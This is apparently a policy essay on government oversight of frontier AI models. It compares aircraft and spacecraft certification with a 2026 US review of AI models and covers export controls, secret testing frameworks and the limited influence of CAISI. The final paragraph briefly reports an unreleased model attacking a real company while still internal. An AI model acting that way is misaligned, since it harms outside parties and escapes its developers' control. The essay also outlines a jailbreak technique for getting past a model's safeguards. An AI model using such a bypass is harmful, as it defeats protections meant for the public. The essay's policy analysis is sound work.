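There are serious arguments for delegation. The FAA had used it for decades while American air travel became extremely safe, and manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft best. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. CAISI, with its budget of $10 million, would also have to rely on developers for most testing. The 737 MAX case suggests that CAISI's own staff should handle the newest and most dangerous questions, and that CAISI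 should require developers to report any test result that contradicts an assumption behind an earlier approval.

Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the 737 MAX's pilot training requirements. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines and victims' families. The FAA had also grounded the aircraft for 20 months. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency limited how many Boeing could build each month. An agency with only a purchase contract could have refused its own aircraft, but it could not have stopped sales to other buyers.

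### NASA and its two crew spacecraft

NASA's commercial crew programme is much closer to the proposal for AI. In 2014 the agency signed fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies designed and owned their spacecraft. NASA set the safety requirements, reviewed the companies' work and paid them as they completed agreed milestones. It also had to certify each company's spacecraft before regular missions could begin.

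Many of the requirements were measurable. A spacecraft had to dock with the station and bring its crew home, and the estimated chance of losing the crew could be no higher than 1 in 270. That estimate depended on engineers' assumptions, but a docking attempt clearly succeeded or failed.

| | SpaceX's Crew Dragon | Boeing's Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| First flight without a crew | March 2019: docked and returned safely | December 2019: did not reach the station |
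| Test of the escape system | January 2020: escaped from a rocket in flight | November 2019: escaped from a launch pad, but one of three parachutes did not open |
| Major setback before carrying a crew | April 2019: a capsule exploded during a ground test | August 2021: stuck valves stopped a second uncrewed launch, which succeeded in May 2022 |
| First flight with a crew | May 2020: successful | June 2024: thruster failures and helium leaks; returned empty |
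| Result | NASA certified it in November 2020 | In February 2026 NASA ruled out further crewed flights until the technical problems were resolved |

A SpaceX capsule that had just returned from space exploded during a ground test with nobody aboard. SpaceX redesigned the faulty part, and NASA did not fly astronauts on the spacecraft until the escape system had passed its flight test.

Before Starliner's first flight, Boeing tested the spacecraft's software in separate sections. Its programme manager, John Mulholland, later said that one continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. In orbit, the spacecraft's clock was wrong by about 11 hours, and it used so much fuel that it could not reach the space station. According to NASA, a joint review team traced the trouble to two coding errors and an unexpected loss of communication, and also found organisational problems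 at Boeing. The contract had paid for a spacecraft that could dock, but nobody had insisted on the continuous test that might have shown that Starliner was unable to do so.

NASA's engineers were supposed to catch such gaps. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said in July 2020 that they had naturally spent more time on SpaceX's newer approach and perhaps too little on Boeing's traditional one. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by concentrating on a little-known developer and trusting one that had always submitted tidy reports.

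When thrusters failed on Starliner's crewed flight in 2024, Boeing argued that the spacecraft could safely bring its two astronauts home. NASA disagreed, returned it empty and brought the astronauts back the following March in a SpaceX capsule. NASA had engineers competent to challenge Boeing and another way to get its people home. Keeping two suppliers had been expensive. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the programme.

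NASA had still approved Boeing's Starliner test flight. In February 2026 it classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the category it had used for the Columbia and Challenger space shuttle disasters, although this time nobody died. Investigators blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). They found "critical vulnerabilities" in NASA's oversight model and in Starliner's propulsion, according to Wattles's *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. The inquiry led to 61 recommendations (Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar, 2026).

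### Why some checks worked, and how AI differs

Clear requirements were not enough on their own. Contractors ignored many of the 110 in the cybersecurity standard because few officials ever checked. Independent checks help only if the people doing them know enough to judge the work. NASA's engineers could dispute Boeing's analysis of the thrusters, but the FAA's certification engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Even NASA's engineers missed problems when they trusted a familiar company too much.

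The overseer also has to be willing to refuse approval. NASA refused to let its astronauts return in Starliner. The Pentagon, however, kept buying from contractors whose security it had not verified, then suspended the outside assessments when suppliers threatened to leave. An agency with only one usable AI model would face similar pressure. Buying from two developers would make it easier to reject a model that failed its test, much as SpaceX's capsule made it easier for NASA to send Starliner home empty.

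NASA had an unusually strong reason to be careful because its own astronauts were aboard. The Pentagon had a direct interest in protecting its secrets, but a theft from one small supplier might go unnoticed for years. An agency that uses Model M to search case files may have even less reason to care whether the public version could help a criminal attack a hospital. If a testing clause is meant to protect people outside the buying agency, someone other than that agency therefore needs to enforce it, or at least see the results.

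AI testing methods are also much less settled. NASA could check whether a spacecraft docked, but a model that fails a hacking test may succeed with better supporting software, so a testing clause can't define success as simply.

Frontier models also change much faster than aircraft or contractors' networks. A CMMC certificate normally lasts three years, and Crew Dragon took just over six years from contract to certification, but a certificate for Model M could be out of date within months. The Pentagon could not build enough capacity to inspect its contractors every three years, and AI evaluators would have to return far more often.

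The small number of frontier developers helps enforcement, as does the low cost of repeating many AI tests. Boeing set aside $410 million after Starliner's first failure, mainly to cover another uncrewed flight. By contrast, the median run of AISI's network attack test on GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An agency with access to the model could rerun a test that gave a suspicious result many times for less than the cost of one CMMC assessment, provided it had staff who could judge the test's quality.

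## What happened when the US government reviewed AI models in 2026

NASA could overrule Boeing in 2024 because it had written safety requirements, engineers who understood the spacecraft and another way to bring its astronauts home. The US government had much less to rely on when it began to review frontier models. In June 2026, weeks before officials finished designing the review, the government forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

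### Who decides what under Executive Order 14409

The review grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and shared only with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model's hacking ability drew sustained attention from Wall Street and government officials, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. President Trump was ready to issue an order in May but postponed it. David Sacks, who had helped persuade him to wait, relented after officials shortened the review period, according to reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

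Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The threshold itself, which officials set in secret |
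| Whether a particular model has passed the threshold | The director of the NSA, on the usual reading | How a developer could dispute the answer |
| Whether officials see the model early | The developer, which can offer up to 30 days' access | What happens if the review is late or the two sides disagree |
| Who else gets the model early | The developer and the government together | What makes an organisation a "trusted partner" |
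| Whether the public gets the model | The developer | Whether officials will use other laws to intervene |

The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with its trusted partners, which may be long before any public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have exclusive access. A developer and the government could therefore agree to withhold the model from everyone else indefinitely.

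Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies can't opt out of the NSA's part in this, because the agency has to build its test whether or not they cooperate. The agency could presumably run the test on a model already on sale, but it still needs the developer's help to examine one before release.

The order most clearly gives the NSA's director the power to choose the threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes this to include the final decision on which models are covered, and emphasises that an intelligence agency makes that decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. A good reason to choose the NSA is that it knows far more than NIST about how hostile states attack computer networks.

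But as Mingyan Liu objected in her article for the Federation of American Scientists, nobody outside the agency would be able to catch its mistakes. Suppose the secret threshold is eight successful attacks in twelve attempts. Model M succeeded nine times in its first round of tests, partly because of a misconfigured router, and only seven times after the evaluators fixed it. If the NSA designs the network, sets the threshold and scores the result, it may never discover the router problem, and Model M will wrongly count as a covered frontier model.

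The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so a model that is good at breaking into networks is useful to it. By April it had reportedly begun using Mythos. The agency might therefore want to restrict a powerful model to a few trusted users for longer than public safety requires, or to rush the review of a model it wants to use. There is no evidence that it has done either, but the order includes no outside check that would reveal it.

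### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had announced only days earlier. The company disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model.

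The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't describe the security concern, and officials had given evidence only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any workaround.

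Anthropic also said that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. A weak demonstration also doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless, because it shows that a safeguard can be bypassed but not how much a skilled attacker could gain by bypassing it. Officials who feared the worst had some reason to act before they knew how serious the flaw was, but much less reason to leave the company unsure what it had to fix.

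On 26 June the government let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

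Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The classifier also blocked more of customers' harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong" both times. If that account is accurate, CAISI's tests supported Fable's return much more than its removal.

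### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed officials the model's capabilities, they asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users and said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

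On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July after the public had waited 13 days. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement of the limited release, in which the company said it limited the release because the government had asked it to and mentioned no test result.

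OpenAI had more freedom to refuse than Anthropic, which was under a legal order. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models overnight, and it could reasonably expect the same treatment. The two cases show that the government can change when and how a frontier model reaches the public, even without a law on AI testing, but they don't show that this made the public safer.

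### A framework that only the companies could see

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final. The administration invited companies to a briefing the next day. Under the order, officials were supposed to design the framework with AI developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details on the morning of the briefing.

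The White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that were both secret and voluntary, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish a review's findings or even disclose that the review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

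A secret review can still make a model safer, because officials can tell the developer about a flaw and the developer can fix it, but it can't do much to reassure anyone else. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that people want government evaluations because they want a second opinion on a company's claims. If they can't see the criteria, they may suspect that officials approved a model to favour a friendly company or restricted one to punish a hostile company.

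Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask him to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the review. They accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for security reasons. The signatories included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, so the criticism didn't come only from Trump's usual opponents.

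They also worried that sharing a framework with only the largest companies could help those companies influence the rules and leave smaller competitors behind. A small developer that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what that involved. Just Security makes a similar argument about the whole order. It suggests that large companies may prefer informal dealings with the White House to a public law, as long as they keep their access to officials.

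In June, even the large companies could not have known the requirements in advance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration itself didn't seem to know what precautions would satisfy it. The August briefing presumably helped the companies that attended, but the hacking threshold remains classified. Model M's developer could strengthen its safeguards months before launch if it knew the standard. Otherwise, it may learn what officials want only when they ask for a delay.

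The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently didn't stop all such sharing, because AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November.

### An approval system or a response to a real danger

The Center for American Progress' article, also by Adam Conner, describes the review as a licensing system in all but name. He argued that the government was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. The centre is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June. Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, reported by the Miami Herald,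 supports that conclusion.

Conner called the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, which disclaims any intention to create a licensing requirement. Legally, the contradiction is less clear. The disclaimer means that one section of the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using the export-control powers it already had, which another section preserves. For a company whose model has disappeared from the market, though, the effect is much the same whichever law the government used.

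The administration's defenders can point to the serious threat from models like Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws. Officials feared that the armed forces or intelligence agencies of China and Russia might misuse such models. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a more modest comparison to sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, whose export governments have long controlled.

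The restrictions were also short. Anthropic's lasted 18 days and ended after the company made a specific repair, and OpenAI's lasted less than two weeks. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objected that this administration's secrecy and record of retaliation gave the public little reason to trust it.

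Because the Pentagon had tried to drive Anthropic out of government business, many people suspected that officials restricted its model out of a grudge. The Brennan Center reported that allies of the administration denied this. The limits on GPT-5.6 partly support the denial, because officials restricted OpenAI's model too, even though OpenAI was on much better terms with the government. But they asked OpenAI for a limited launch and gave Anthropic a legal order, and the public evidence doesn't explain the difference. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic's model, Fable, was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

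These two readings are compatible, since a government can have an approval system and use it for good reasons. The evidence that companies needed approval is strong for June and July but weaker for later reviews, which may have been closer to what the order promised. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to a cybersecurity model before release, and in early September Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra "productive".

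It is much harder to judge whether the response was proportionate. If Fable would otherwise have helped somebody shut down a hospital, an 18-day suspension did little harm by comparison. But if Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from GPT-5.5, the suspension did a lot of harm to Anthropic and its customers for almost no benefit. Anthropic says the second description is correct, but outsiders have no government test result to check this against.

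### Testers without much influence

CAISI could have supplied such a result. It had apparently run its own tests on the model a few days before the suspension, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISI also played only a minor role when officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

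This weakness differs from that in the Boeing 737 MAX case, where the government's engineers didn't know enough about the aircraft. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. The staff seem to have known a good deal about Fable, but neither the companies nor the rest of the government was legally required to listen to them.

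CAISI is also short of money. Transformer estimated CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, made up of its regular $10 million and half of a two-year government loan. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies kept private, and it did find important ones in 2025. Still, the comparison suggests that AISI was getting more out of its access.

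The House bill that would establish CAISI in law would also raise its funding to $20 million, the most the House's spending rules allowed. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million. Funding at either level would not require officials to wait for a test result before restricting a model, or to explain why they ignored one.

The agencies that had to build the new review had problems with staffing, leadership and expertise. In June the Brennan Center reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had avoided deep cuts but had lost leaders in a political purge. The Treasury understands threats to banks but has little experience with AI. The Congressional Research Service reported that the order provided no new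 money.

CAISI's independence was in doubt too. The White House removed Collin Burns within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, the third testing chief to leave in about a year according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of NIST has been doing the job temporarily since then. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's newest testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which had been outsiders' best means of comparing its findings with the government's decisions.

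Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both effects are possible. After its experience in June, CAISI could benefit from more influence, but testers who depend on the White House for that influence may hesitate to report findings it would dislike.

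The administration has also given intelligence and defence officials a larger role. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. He also appointed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that this approach treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

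In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies had joined the review. Wide access would let the NSA compare developers and notice a dangerous model that its maker had underestimated. It would also put sensitive details about every leading model in one place, which the Congressional Research Service warned could attract hackers.

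### The request about cryptography

At the start of December, the government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit research rather than a release. Each company had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep online messages and payments secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

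The concern had a factual basis. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI had led to a new and valid discovery, though he saw no immediate danger. If a company published a way to break a common form of encryption, criminals could use it before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that the research was continuing.

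The companies had apparently publicly resisted at least part of a government request, which neither had done with its June release. Acting together may have made this easier, since neither would fall behind the other. They may also have accepted the narrower version of the request, because their statement is compatible with research by small teams that consult the NSA.

The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it could want a weakness kept quiet until everyone had repaired it, or until it had used the weakness itself. The executive order's framework deals with access to models before release and doesn't settle what the agency may ask of a company's research, so the companies had to decide for themselves how much of the request to accept.

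### Dangers other than hacking

The order's test measures only cyber capabilities, and the reported reason for suspending Fable was also a cyber risk. The unpublished framework may go further, but the order doesn't require it to. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from the broader safety concerns of President Biden's 2023 order towards security.

If Model M failed every attack on the simulated network but could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it would fall below a threshold for hacking. CAISI might discover the danger under its own voluntary agreement with the developer, since CAISI's work includes biological and chemical weapons. But officials have no rule for what to do with that finding, and CAISI can no longer publish it. The risk isn't remote, since Anthropic reported in September that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists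 to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

A hacking test is also a poor way to predict what a model will do without instructions. The NSA could have given a very high hacking score to the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July without knowing that it would attack a real company. The order's 30 days of access come shortly before a developer shares a model with outsiders, but this attack happened while the model was still internal to OpenAI.
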